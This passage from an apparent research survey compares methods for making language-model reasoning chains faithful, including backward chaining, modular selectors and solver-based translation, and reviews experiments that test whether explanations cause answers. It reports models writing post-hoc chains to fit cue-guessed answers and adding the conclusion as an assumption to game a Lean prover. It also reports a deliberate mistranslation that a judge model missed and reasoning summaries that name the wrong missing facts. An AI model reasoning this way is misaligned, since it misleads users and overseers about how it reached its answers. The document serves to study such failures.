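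That pattern is a good cue. In 9.2% of the questions that need at least one step, the statement is word for word the conclusion of a rule, and 98.9% of those statements are provable. The word "not" is another cue, because most statements that contain it are false and most others are true. A model could use such cues to get the right label and then write a chain to match. The hand check can't confirm that PaLM did this, because PaLM may instead have made up a fact and then used it to reach the answer. But the check does show that PaLM didn't write a valid proof for nearly three quarters of these correct answers.

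LAMBADA's modules receive only a goal and a few sentences, so they have less opportunity to use cues that link a whole rule base to a label. When Kazemi and colleagues replaced the names, adjectives, verbs and sentence templates with new ones, LAMBADA's accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Writing the steps backward without the program

Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, LAMBADA works backward and uses a program to control the search. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kazemi and colleagues gave PaLM worked examples whose proofs run from the goal to the facts, and had it write the whole chain in one go.

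Answer accuracy was about the same in both directions. Forward chains did better when the data included "unknown" questions, and backward chains did better when it didn't. But on depth-5 questions that the model answered correctly, only 28% of forward chains had correct proofs, and the share was substantially lower for backward chains. Because the backward chains' proofs were worse but their answers were not, Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the backward version relied even more on cues.

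LAMBADA's advantage therefore can't come from the order of the steps alone. A likely reason is that a backward step is a guess until the search reaches the facts. If two rules conclude "quiet", a model writing backward has to choose one before checking whether that rule's conditions hold. LAMBADA can return to the other rule, but a chain modelled on finished proofs contains no examples of going back. In a forward chain, each step already has its support when the model writes it.

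Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, had found a similar split in models trained from scratch. The models had to work out family relations from stories, such as how Florence is related to Betty if Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter. The researchers trained transformers with about 2.5 million parameters on stories with 2, 4 or 6 relations and tested them on stories with 2 to 10. Some models learned to write forward proofs before the answer, some to write the same proofs in reverse, and some to give only the answer.

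On stories written in simple template sentences, models that wrote backward proofs gave more correct answers than models that wrote forward proofs, but fewer of their proofs were valid. Models that wrote no proof tended to give the most correct answers.

Gontier and colleagues' explanation concerns where the answer appears in the proof and has little to do with search. A reversed proof has the answer in its first sentence, always at the same distance from the end of the story, so the model can easily find it again and copy it. In a forward proof, the answer comes last, at a position that depends on the proof's length.

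A model must also work out more before it starts writing a reversed proof. In the first sentence of the example, Florence is Betty's granddaughter because she is the sister of Gregorio, Betty's grandson. But Gregorio's relationship to Betty isn't given in the story, and the proof derives it only in the second sentence. To write the first sentence correctly, the model must already have worked out both steps internally. This makes the reversed proof an answer followed by its explanation, even though the model states the answer again at the end. Real backward chaining doesn't require working out the steps in advance, because one can write "to prove that Anne is quiet, prove that she is rough" before knowing whether Anne is rough.

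When the researchers supplied the correct proof, every model trained on proofs beat the models without proofs on stories of up to six relations. The proof-trained models could therefore use a correct proof, but the proofs they wrote themselves were often too poor to help. Gontier and colleagues warn that such models may produce their proofs separately from the computation behind the answer, which could mislead users into thinking they have an explanation.

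### Putting a solver in charge

Lee and Hwang (2024), in *SymBa*, moved more of the work from the model to the program. They argue that LAMBADA leaves out parts of the standard backward-chaining algorithm, such as carrying a variable's value from one condition to the next. Given the rule "If someone is young and round, Charlie is cold", LAMBADA checks separately whether someone is young and whether someone is round. It can therefore conclude that Charlie is cold when Alan is young, Bob is round and nobody is both.

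As published, LAMBADA also handles negation poorly because it has no negation as failure. For the rule "Kind people who are not young are big", it would try to prove "Anne is not young", get "unknown" and abandon the rule, even though the condition holds under the closed-world assumption.

SymBa starts with a conventional solver whose database is empty. Given the goal "Anne is quiet", the solver fails to prove it and calls the language model, which looks for a relevant sentence, finds R2 and translates it into a logical formula. A program checks that the formula matches the goal before adding it to the database. The solver then tries again, fails to prove "Anne is rough" and calls the model for a sentence relevant to that goal. The solver handles all decisions about variables, backtracking and when to stop.

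Lee and Hwang compared the methods with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 ProofWriter questions under the closed-world assumption.

| Method | Answers right | Tokens for 300 questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 70.5% | 0.2 million | 0.6 hours |
| LAMBADA | 69.7% | 6.6 million | 24 hours |
| SymBa | 79.8% | 0.9 million | 1.2 hours |

LAMBADA's advantage over chain of thought disappeared in this test, while it used about 33 times as many tokens. The worked examples for chain of thought listed each proof from the goal down, so this was a comparison with backward chains. Most of LAMBADA's errors came from negation. It answered only 4.7% of the questions correctly whose proof involves a negation, compared with 72.2% for SymBa. On provable questions without negation, LAMBADA did better, with 73.2% against 59.6%. (LAMBADA's scores by type of question average out at 61.6%, not the 69.7% given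 for the whole set, so at least one of its figures must be off.)

SymBa's errors confirm that selecting relevant rules is the hard part for a model, and even a perfect solver can't use a rule that the model never finds. SymBa found about 92% of the relevant rules when they concerned a particular thing, such as a wire, but only about 51% when they had a variable, as in "If someone is red then they are round".

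When Lee and Hwang stopped the solver from going back to try another rule, its accuracy on the bird and circuit questions fell from 94.4% to 82.9%.

### Better forward search

Forward systems have since adopted some of the same bookkeeping. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) starts from one fact and asks a model which rules that fact could help satisfy. If a selected rule still lacks a condition, a second prompt asks the model to find the missing fact in a store of given and derived facts. For R1, the system might start from "Anne is kind", select the rule and then look up "Anne is cold". It never chooses all three sentences at once, so the number of comparisons grows linearly rather than combinatorially. The system also uses the store to reject repeated conclusions.

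He and Roy ran the earlier methods with the same models. With GPT-4o, the shares of correct proofs were as follows.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA variant | ParaRules | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference (forward) | 68.0% | 91.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Chain of thought | 73.5% | 83.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| LAMBADA (backward) | 86.7% | 93.5% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| LogicTree (mainly forward) | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% |

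In He and Roy's test, LAMBADA still beats Selection-Inference, as it did in 2022, but a forward system with a memory beats LAMBADA by 14 points. LAMBADA also beats chain of thought, which it did not do in Lee and Hwang's test. He and Roy score proofs and allow the label "unknown", whereas Lee and Hwang score only true or false answers, which a model can more easily get right without a proof.

LogicTree uses the goal to guide its search. It starts with facts about the person in the statement and first tries the rules that share words with the statement. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) builds this kind of guidance into the model itself by training it to write correct proofs efficiently, using a training signal from A\*, a search method that works forward but uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to decide what to try next. So a system can search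 forward and still avoid most irrelevant conclusions, which was the main way backward search saved work.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a result in favour of the backward direction in *From Hypothesis to Premises*. Their system, HBLR, translates the clearer sentences into logic, assumes the conclusion is true and tests it against the premises. With GPT-4, it answered 89.4% of ProofWriter questions correctly, compared with 81.2% for a forward version, and was ahead by an average of 5.7 points across five datasets.

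This comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, however, because the forward version uses an ordinary chain of thought, while HBLR uses a loop that repeatedly revises its hypothesis. Assuming a conclusion also differs from backward chaining. The proof is sound if the model finds a condition among the premises that would prove the conclusion. Finding only a consequence of the conclusion there does not prove it. For example, if "Anne is smart" implies "Anne is cold", and Anne is cold, she still need not be smart. HBLR's published algorithm relies on the model to distinguish conditions that would prove the conclusion from consequences of it.

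The better direction may also depend on the problem. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) trained models to choose between forward and backward reasoning in mathematics. Its most accurate model worked backward on 12% of grade-school problems and 30% of harder ones from the MATH dataset, but on 79% of a set made up mainly of problems that call for backward reasoning.

### Reasoning models and deeper proofs

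Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, have reduced the need for an external program on shallow problems. In the tests of HBLR, plain chain of thought with GPT-4 answered 68.1% of ProofWriter questions correctly, 21 points below HBLR. With DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, plain chain of thought reached 86.3%, six points below HBLR. On PrOntoQA, it reached 99.6% with DeepSeek-R1, so a better search could add at most 0.4 points.

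Problems with deeper proofs are still difficult. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models on proofs up to 22 steps deep. The rule bases are written in Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter works by backward chaining. Each conclusion has only one rule, so the models never have to choose between rules or backtrack, but they must check every branch. Half of the queries are provable, so guessing scores 50%.

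All the models were close to perfect on shallow problems, and most were near chance beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

Length as well as depth makes these problems hard. The median rule base grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, and the proof uses all of it. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so copying out every rule and fact would take nearly the whole limit. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same rule bases of about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had answered 99.1% of the depth-0 questions correctly on the original short rule bases, so length and depth each lower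 accuracy.

As the problems got deeper, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 others, it named a fact that the rule base does prove. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful to the actual derivation. A wrong reason shows that the chain is invalid, but not that it is unfaithful in the stricter sense, since the model may really have overlooked the fact it reported as missing.

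The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which may well do better. None of these studies ran LAMBADA around a reasoning model. LAMBADA still outperforms Selection-Inference with newer models, but its advantage over chain of thought depends on the test, and LogicTree now outperforms it. A strong reasoning model can now solve most problems on shallow rule bases without external search. A program that keeps track of open goals could still help on deep ones, because losing track of those goals causes many of the errors.

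## Systems that compute the answer from the chain

A program that controls a language model can also limit what each call to the model receives. Suppose one call picks a rule and some facts, and a second call gets only those sentences and writes what follows from them. A hint in the prompt or the rest of the rule base can then affect what the second call writes only through the choice of sentences. If an ordinary program then takes the answer from the written conclusions, the answer has to come from the chain. LAMBADA applies this idea backward from the goal, while other systems apply it forward from the facts or have the model translate the whole question for a solver.

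### How FaiRR restricts each step

Sanyal and colleagues found that the iterative ProofWriter's conclusion could change when they added a sentence outside the proof it cited. They designed FaiRR to rule this out. FaiRR has four components. In the table, "facts" include any conclusions FaiRR has already written.

| Component | What it receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector (RoBERTa) | The statement, all facts, all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
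| Fact selector (RoBERTa) | The statement, the chosen rule, all facts | One or more facts |
| Composer (T5) | The chosen rule and the chosen facts | A new conclusion |
| Solver (an ordinary program) | The statement and all conclusions | True, false or unknown |

If every component works correctly, FaiRR handles "Anne is quiet" like this:

1. The rule selector reads the statement, F1 to F3 and R1 to R4, and picks R1.
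2. The fact selector reads the statement, R1 and the facts, and picks F1 and F2.
3. The composer reads R1, F1 and F2 and writes "Anne is rough", which the program adds to the facts.
4. In the second round, the selectors pick R2 and "Anne is rough", and the composer writes "Anne is quiet".
5. The rule selector gives the stop signal. The solver searches for the statement by matching strings, finds it and returns "true". It would return "false" if it had found the negation, and "unknown" if it had found neither.

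Write s for the statement, F for the facts and R for the rules. One round then computes

r = RuleSelector(s, F, R), f = FactSelector(s, r, F), c = Composer(r, f).

The conclusion c depends only on the selected rule r and facts f. Adding "Steve is blue" to the rule base can change c only by changing which rule or facts the selectors pick, and the proof would show that change.

This kind of faithfulness doesn't require backward chaining, since FaiRR achieves it while working forward from the facts. Backward chaining also doesn't guarantee it, since IBR builds its proof backward but chooses its answer before starting the proof.

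### What the restriction did to the scores

Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR and the iterative ProofWriter on proofs of up to three steps. They then tested both on similar data and on versions with names or attributes that were not in the training data.

| Test data | ProofWriter, answers | FaiRR, answers | ProofWriter, proofs | FaiRR, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
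| Familiar words, depth 3 | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| New names | 89.6% | 96.8% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| New names, depth 3 | 72.7% | 89.8% | 67.8% | 85.7% |
| New attributes | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| New names and attributes | 94.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 94.3% |

On familiar data, the restriction lowered FaiRR's score by 0.6 points overall and by about three at depth 3. With new names, FaiRR did much better than ProofWriter, even on one-step questions (96.0% against 79.1%). Sanyal and colleagues conclude that FaiRR relies less on misleading patterns tied to names. With new attributes, however, ProofWriter did slightly better. It also did better when both names and attributes were new than when only the names were, so unfamiliar names can't fully explain its weaker results with new names.

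The researchers also examined 50 errors from each system. In FaiRR, 80% came from the rule selector stopping too early, and the other 20% from the composer drawing a wrong conclusion. ProofWriter stopped too early in 50% of its errors, drew a wrong conclusion in 30%, and wrote something that made no sense in 20%. Errors in FaiRR are easier to trace because each component's input and output are recorded.

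### Selection-Inference and the problem of stopping

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) had applied the same separation to a general-purpose model without training it for the task. Their selection step gives the model the question, the facts and rules, and five worked examples. When they let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts, so they had it score every sentence in the rule base as a possible continuation and took the most probable one. The inference step receives only the selected sentences and writes one new fact, which the program adds to the existing facts.

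A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.8% this way on ten reasoning tasks, five of them from ProofWriter. With a chain of thought, it averaged 41.3%, and a model 40 times larger reached 44.0%. Training the small model on single steps raised its ProofWriter score from 57.9% to 79.0%. The inference part learned its task almost perfectly within 300 training steps, while the selection part trained for 40,000 steps and remained less accurate, especially on deeper problems.

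Selection-Inference runs for a fixed number of rounds and takes the last inference as its answer. If the question is whether Anne is quiet, one round would end at "Anne is rough", which doesn't answer it, and a third round might produce an inference about Bob.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, added a halter, a component that decides when to stop. On multiple-choice science questions, the halter reads the question and the latest inference after each step, then outputs whether it can answer. If it can, a second prompt leaves out the question and asks which choice best matches the inference. If the system reaches its step limit first, it returns "unknown". The model also now selects sentences by number, so it can't invent one.

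They also trained a value function, a model that estimates whether the latest step of a partial chain is correct. The system tries several next steps and continues only from the chains with the best estimates. On ProofWriter, this search raised accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% overall, and from 38.4% to 63.4% on five-step questions. When the researchers gave the halter correct proofs, it answered almost every question correctly, so the remaining errors came from the chains.

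### Removing the facts

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether their system uses what it is given. They kept only the rules needed for the proof in each ProofWriter problem and removed all the facts, which made a valid proof impossible. They ran the same test on a model of the same size that writes a whole proof and then an answer in one output, much like a chain of thought.

That second model wrote its proof first, but its accuracy hardly depended on the facts the proof was supposed to start from. It answered 65.4% of the questions correctly with those facts and 61.2% without them. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that it looked for a rule whose conclusion matched the question. It may also have made up the missing facts and reasoned from those.

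Their own system fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it answered "unknown" 69.7% of the time, which is the right response. But when it gave a definite answer, as it did for the other 30.3% of the questions, it was right about 97% of the time (29.5/30.3), whereas guessing would have given 50%. The rules that remained must have pointed to the answer, and some component must have passed that information on without a valid proof.

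The halter is one candidate. For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan used a simpler one-stage halter that reads the question together with the last inference. They argue that this is safe because every statement in the dataset also occurs in negated form, so the answer cannot be guessed from the question alone. But the question and a rule together can provide strong clues to it. If the last inference merely repeats the rule that rough people are quiet, a halter that also reads the question "Anne is quiet" could answer "true" from the matching word. The selector also reads the question and could have contributed by picking the rule containing that word.

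On the science questions, where the second stage of the halter doesn't read the question, the researchers swapped in facts from a different problem. Their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of the model that writes its proof and answer together fell from 64.6% to 30.0%.

### What a selector can still decide

Both of FaiRR's selectors read the statement, which lets the system skip irrelevant conclusions such as "Bob is kind". However, they could also predict the answer and choose sentences to fit it. For example, if the rule selector has learned that statements are usually true when the rule base is long, as BERT did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it might keep selecting rules when the rule base is long and stop early when it is short.

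The harm this does depends on the answer. If the composer makes no mistakes, FaiRR returns "true" or "false" only after deriving the statement or its negation from the facts, and that derivation is a proof regardless of why the selector chose those sentences. But FaiRR returns "unknown" without a proof whenever the selector stops before the statement or its negation appears, so the user can't tell whether the selector completed the search or guessed that there was nothing to find. Most of FaiRR's errors on provable statements occur because the selector stops too early and FaiRR returns "unknown".

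In principle, a selector could also send the composer a hidden signal. If two sets of facts both satisfied a rule, the selector's choice between them could signal whether to write the statement or its negation. Separate training makes this unlikely. Sanyal and colleagues trained each component on its own part of single steps, and Creswell and Shanahan never trained their whole system to get final answers right, so training did not reward such a code. Training the components together for correct answers would weaken that protection.

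The composer is a neural network, so its design doesn't show how it gets from R1, F1 and F2 to "Anne is rough". It might apply the rule, or it might have learned to attach a rule's last word to the name in the facts. Both methods give the right conclusion here, but the second would give the same conclusion even if the facts didn't satisfy the rule.

### Handing the reasoning to a solver

A conventional solver removes this uncertainty because its steps are explicit. The language model translates the problem into code or logic, and the solver computes the answer from the translation.

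Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) had models write chains that mix English comments with code, then ran the code to get the answer. With OpenAI's Codex, this beat an ordinary chain of thought on grade-school maths (72.3% against 63.3%) and on stories about family relations (58.9% against 48.5%). When Codex had to predict the result of its own code instead of running it, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 50.8 points, so Codex evidently had not computed most of those answers before the code ran.

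However, only the code affects the answer. Nothing in the main experiments required the English comments to match the code, so they may describe steps the solver never used. On questions that depend on general knowledge, the model also answers the sub-questions from memory and writes the results into the code. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model supplies both densities and the solver only compares them. On StrategyQA, a dataset of such questions, the method scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for chain of thought. Lyu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the solving stage and that the translation remains opaque.

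Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, translated whole problems into logic. For rule bases they used a solver that chains forward and backward. They describe the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". The condition matters a great deal. Suppose the model drops a condition from R1 and writes

Kind(x) → Rough(x).

Bob is young, so he is kind by R3, rough by the faulty rule, quiet by R2 and smart by R4. The solver returns "true" for "Bob is smart" with a proof that is logically valid but relies on the faulty rule.

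Pan and colleagues' results with GPT-4 suggest that such errors were common:

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

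About a fifth of the ProofWriter translations ran without error but gave the wrong answer. Letting GPT-4 revise its translations using the solver's error messages raised the share that ran on FOLIO from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell slightly to 79.9%. Error messages can identify syntax errors but not missing conditions. When a translation didn't run, Logic-LM used a chain of thought instead, which doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the written reasoning. This happened for two thirds of the law school puzzles.

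*LINC* (2023) used a similar design with first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", and improved on its baselines in nearly every setting. Its mistakes differed in kind and frequency from those of chain of thought, so the two methods may complement each other.

### Translations that fit the answer

Newer models are much better at translating problems into formal logic, but they can also solve many of those problems without a solver. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) cites studies up to 2025 in which formal translation with a solver beat direct prompting on multi-step logic. Researchers have since examined whether models translate the problem faithfully or write the translation to fit an answer.

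*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof, and then prove or refute the conclusion. When a single call did both the translation and the proof, the paper found no systematic cheating. The models tended to report failure instead, and 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct.

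The researchers then split the work into two calls, the first for the translation and the second for the proof, with instructions not to change the translation. Accuracy on definite verdicts fell to between 70% and 91%. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added assumptions during the second call, and in more than half of those cases the added assumption was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it made errors earlier, in the translation. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the model had to decide whether the country won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem left out the fact that those games took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that reading the premise as a claim about the Olympics would make the theorem trivial, but then translated it that way, which made the premise identical to the conclusion.

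Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the proof stage used exactly the formulas it received. A second model, which Kim and colleagues used as a judge, also failed to detect the mistranslation. The experiment didn't isolate the stages very well, since the translator had access to the conclusion and the prover had access to the original English.

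In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined what reasoning models write before they produce a program. They collected 2,000 outputs from three open-weight models on scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. They prompted the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning traces contained attempts to solve the problem, and 77% stated a complete answer.

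Most of the programs still computed the answer afresh. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) copied at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of those simply printed it. Running a program that only prints the answer adds nothing to the reasoning, which is all in the free text before the code. None of the 19 printed answers that came from a wrong trace was correct, whereas 32% of the independent programs that followed a wrong trace still reached the correct answer. When the trace was right, both kinds of program nearly always passed, so testing the output can't distinguish them.

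Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving by only about a quarter, but hiding the values worked much better. On the two scheduling datasets, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran, which removed 97% of the text devoted to solving with no loss of accuracy. This method applies the principle behind FaiRR's composer to the translator, which can't write a program around an answer it can't work out. For rule bases, a designer could have the model translate the facts and rules before it receives the statement.

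That would stop the translation from being tailored to the statement, but it would not prevent ordinary mistakes. To find these, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate a formula back into English and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In tests on Texas statutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check can still miss an omission in the first translation. If R1 becomes "Kind(x) → Rough(x)", the English version will be "Kind people are rough", and translating that gives the same faulty formula.

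### Which link is guaranteed, and what it costs

All these designs guarantee a link between a written object and the next result, but they differ in what the object is and how much a model decides before it is written.

| System | What the design guarantees | What a model decides with the question in view |
|---|---|---|
| FaiRR | Each conclusion depends only on the chosen rule and facts, and the answer only on the statement and the list of conclusions | Which rule and facts to use, and when to stop |
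| Selection-Inference | Each inference depends only on the selected sentences, and the last inference is the answer | Which sentences to select |
| Creswell and Shanahan's system | The same for each inference; the answer also depends on the choices or, for ProofWriter, the question | Which sentences to select, which chains to keep, and when to stop |
| Faithful CoT and Logic-LM | The solver's result depends only on the code or formulas | The whole translation |

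The effect on accuracy varies. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored 12 points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter but 16 points lower on PrOntoQA. On science questions with irrelevant facts mixed in, Creswell and Shanahan's system scored 72.9%, while a version that wrote its whole proof in one output and used the same halter and search scored 76.2%. However, the whole-proof version made up facts in 40% of the problems, while Creswell and Shanahan's system never did.

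Step-by-step systems also need many runs of a model. FaiRR takes seven runs to answer "Anne is quiet", three for each of the two conclusions and one to stop. It is still 3.5 times faster than the iterative ProofWriter, which derives everything it can. Searching over several chains adds more runs. If Creswell and Shanahan's system kept three chains and tried four continuations of each, every further step would take 12 selections, 12 inferences and 12 evaluations.

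The hardest limit to remove is the range of tasks these systems can handle. FaiRR and the two Selection-Inference systems assume that someone has supplied all the relevant facts, and a solver can use only what the translation contains. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models scored higher than solvers on legal reasoning because they filled gaps with assumptions that the text did not support. Given the same contracts, the solvers often returned "neutral" because the formulas lacked the assumption needed to connect premise and conclusion.

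## Experiments that supply the answer first or plant a hint

In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer may not depend on the written steps, so researchers have to test whether it does. One way is to ask the model for its answer before its explanation. The model can't have used the explanation to reach that answer, so comparing the results with those from the usual order helps show what the written steps contribute. Researchers also add a suggested answer to the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

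### Explaining before and after the answer

The oldest of these comparisons is in *e-SNLI*, where small networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers graded explanations by hand on the first 100 test examples. For the system that chose its label first, they counted only the 80 examples it labeled correctly.

| System | Labels right | Explanations right |
|---|---|---|
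| Label only | 84.0% | None written |
| Label first, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Adding an explanation after the label made no difference to accuracy, as we would expect if the explanation plays no part in choosing the label. Making the system derive the label from the explanation lowered accuracy by about two points. The explanations improved, but the change in order can't account for all of the improvement. The researchers selected the label-first system for its label accuracy and trained the explanation-first systems only to explain, and adding attention alone raised the explanation score by another 14 points.

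The explanation-first system without attention got 82% of its labels right but only half of its explanations, so it must have derived some correct labels from faulty explanations whose wording still indicated the label. An answer can therefore depend on an explanation's wording without depending on its logic.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared reasoning before the answer with reasoning after it in Google's LaMDA, a general-purpose model with 137 billion parameters. They suspected that worked examples with reasoning might help only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. If so, the examples should help just as much when the reasoning comes after the answer.

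| Task | Direct answer | Chain first | Chain after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Simpler word problems (MAWPS) | 43.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 59.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 49.0% | 99.6% | 50.2% |

On nearly every task, putting the chain of thought after the answer removed its benefit. On the coin task, LaMDA got about half of the questions right only when it wrote the steps first.

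Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to correct answers on the grade-school problems and found 48 of them sound. Kazemi and colleagues made a similar check of PaLM's chains on rule bases and found only 28% correct. The results probably differ because a model can guess "true" or "false" from cues but can rarely guess a number.

The comparison becomes uninformative once a model can do the task directly. GPT-6 Astra answers 97% of grade-school problems correctly without a chain, so changing the order could lower its accuracy by at most about three points, whether or not it uses a chain when it has one.

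Worked examples can also help independently of the model's own chain. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models on questions that combine two facts, much like a small rule base. For example, if Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the answer to "Who hangs out with a student?" is Mary. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 72.0% right with a direct answer, 86.9% with the explanation first and 81.1% with the explanation afterwards. So 9 of the 15 points it gained came without any written steps before the answer, presumably because the explanations in the worked examples showed it what the task was. Without the test that put the explanation afterwards, all 15 points would have seemed to come from writing out the steps.

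*Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in three newer open-weight models. The models always had to give the answer first. They did best when they then had to justify it, less well when they had to state their confidence, and worst when they had to write a summary. The justification comes too late to help, so the request for it must change how the model computes the answer.

Explaining before answering does not always improve accuracy. On the e-SNLI data, InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 56.8% without explanations, 41.8% when it explained first, and 59.4% when it explained after answering.

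Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations. On the two-fact questions, a program could test whether an explanation agreed with the given text and whether the model's answer followed from the explanation.

| Model and order | Answers right | Explanation agrees with the text | Answer follows from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, explanation after | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
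| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, explanation after | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, its explanation nearly always supported the answer but got the facts wrong about half the time. The model seems to have changed the facts to fit the answer it had already given. When it explained first, it kept closer to the facts, but in about a third of cases its answer did not follow from the explanation, so the answer came at least partly from something other than the stated argument. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the explanation will therefore prefer explanations written after the answer, which had no influence on it.

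### Writing a chain toward a known answer

Some developers now produce post-hoc chains on purpose. They have many questions with good answers but no reasoning connecting the two, so they show a model each question with its answer, have it write the missing steps, and then use those steps to train another model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the known answer shapes such chains. They used three scores for a question Q, a chain R and an answer A, where A is usually a whole written response.

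Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain. The measure excludes words from the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the chain is to predict for a model that can see the answer:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)].

H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. If supplying the answer first makes the model much more certain of each word, the answer is influencing the chain of thought.

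Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished chain reveals about the answer:

A_prob = (ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)) / (−ℓ(A | Q)),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. If an average token of the answer carries two bits of surprise given the question alone, and one bit after the chain, the score is 0.5. A sound proof also makes its conclusion easy to predict, so a high score is not a sign of rationalization by itself. It is useful mainly for comparing chains that support the same answers.

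An obvious remedy is to tell the model to reason step by step and reveal the answer only at the end. The table shows the effect of this instruction, with each score scaled against reference chains.

| How the model wrote the chain | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
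| Skeleton first, then the chain | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to avoid the answer removed a few telltale words but made the chain depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to how people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. The model may have to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, but this is a conjecture. The scores show only that the answer became a better predictor of the next word.

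In their own remedy, the model writes a skeleton before the chain. Each step of the skeleton has a tag, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out values, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then fills in the steps. The skeleton reduces the answer's influence but does not eliminate it, because the answer stays visible throughout.

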